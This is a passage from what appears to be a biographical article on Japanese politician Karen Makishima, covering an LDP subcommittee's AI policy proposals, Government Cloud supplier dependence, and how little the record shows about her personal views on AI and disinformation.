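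The subcommittee also argued that Japan should make itself hard to replace by building on its strength in chip-making equipment and silicon wafers. It saw similar promise in "vertical AI", made for one industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Japanese factories and hospitals have the practical knowledge to train both, but companies keep much of the data to themselves, store it in incompatible formats, and worry about privacy law and trade secrets.

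The same problem of dependence had arisen while Makishima was minister, in a dispute over foreign providers of the Government Cloud. She had defended choosing suppliers on technical ability. By May 2023 all four providers were foreign, and the digital headquarters, with Makishima as secretary-general, admitted in a paper that Japan had fallen behind the big foreign companies in basic cloud infrastructure. It asked the government to weigh economic security and domestic industry in future. The emphasis had changed from her earlier answer, though the paper does not show whether she pressed for the change.

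**From what AI can do to what only humans can do.** The subcommittee used "what only humans can do" to mean the decisions and values for which a person must ultimately take responsibility, even if AI could do the work. It set no fixed boundary and said that Japan would have to keep redrawing the line as the technology improved. It also acknowledged that spreading AI through the economy brings job losses, unstable wages and wider gaps between regions, and it proposed retraining and a stronger safety net to reduce these harms.

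**From more or less regulation to "designing trust".** The subcommittee combined law with technical controls, such as testing and auditing models, and with better public understanding of AI. It wanted the government to reorganise its procedures, budgets and powers as well as give officials AI tools. Rules on identity, liability, tax and social security usually assume that a human makes the application or signs the contract. Once AI agents do these things, the government will have to decide who is responsible. The task resembles Makishima's review of analog regulations but is harder, because using a drone for an inspection does not change who is answerable for it, while having an agent sign a contract puts that in doubt.

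The Cabinet Office's AI policy office also gave priority to vertical and physical AI in *ＡＩ政策の現状*, a presentation from July 2026. It cited a report by the financial group Mizuho, which estimated that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2 per cent of working hours on average, equal to the work of about 12 million people. Officials and party members clearly had similar priorities by then. But two months is a short time for a white paper to change a ministry's plans, and officials and the party may have influenced each other.

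### Her own position on AI

Makishima's personal views on AI are not well documented. The white papers present a committee's agreed position and do not distinguish between members' opinions. The annexes to *AI White Paper 2.0* list the hearings and a working group without naming her, but neither list records which LDP members took part. As secretary-general, she may have helped steer the earlier papers through the headquarters, but that would not show that their arguments reflect her own views.

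Her better-documented remarks on AI, about practical uses such as sign-language translation, date from her time as minister. Even her Carnegie talk in November 2022 was three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Those remarks are a poor guide to her views on AI agents or penalties under the AI Act.

Her views on disinformation are only a little easier to trace. The team she chaired included disinformation in its 2023 cybersecurity proposals. On 10 April 2024, the digital headquarters held a hearing on fake social media accounts and fraudulent advertisements that used the names of well-known people to cheat investors. The entrepreneurs Yusaku Maezawa and Takafumi Horie spoke alongside Taira and government officials. The record lists the speakers but does not include what other members said.

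In her 2026 biography for WorldPride Amsterdam, Makishima describes her work as digital policy, cybersecurity, democratic governance and building an inclusive society through cross-party dialogue. She does not mention AI separately. Her posts in the parliamentary league on LGBTQ+ issues and the party's marriage equality team are part of her work on inclusion, an interest she already had in her first years in the Diet.
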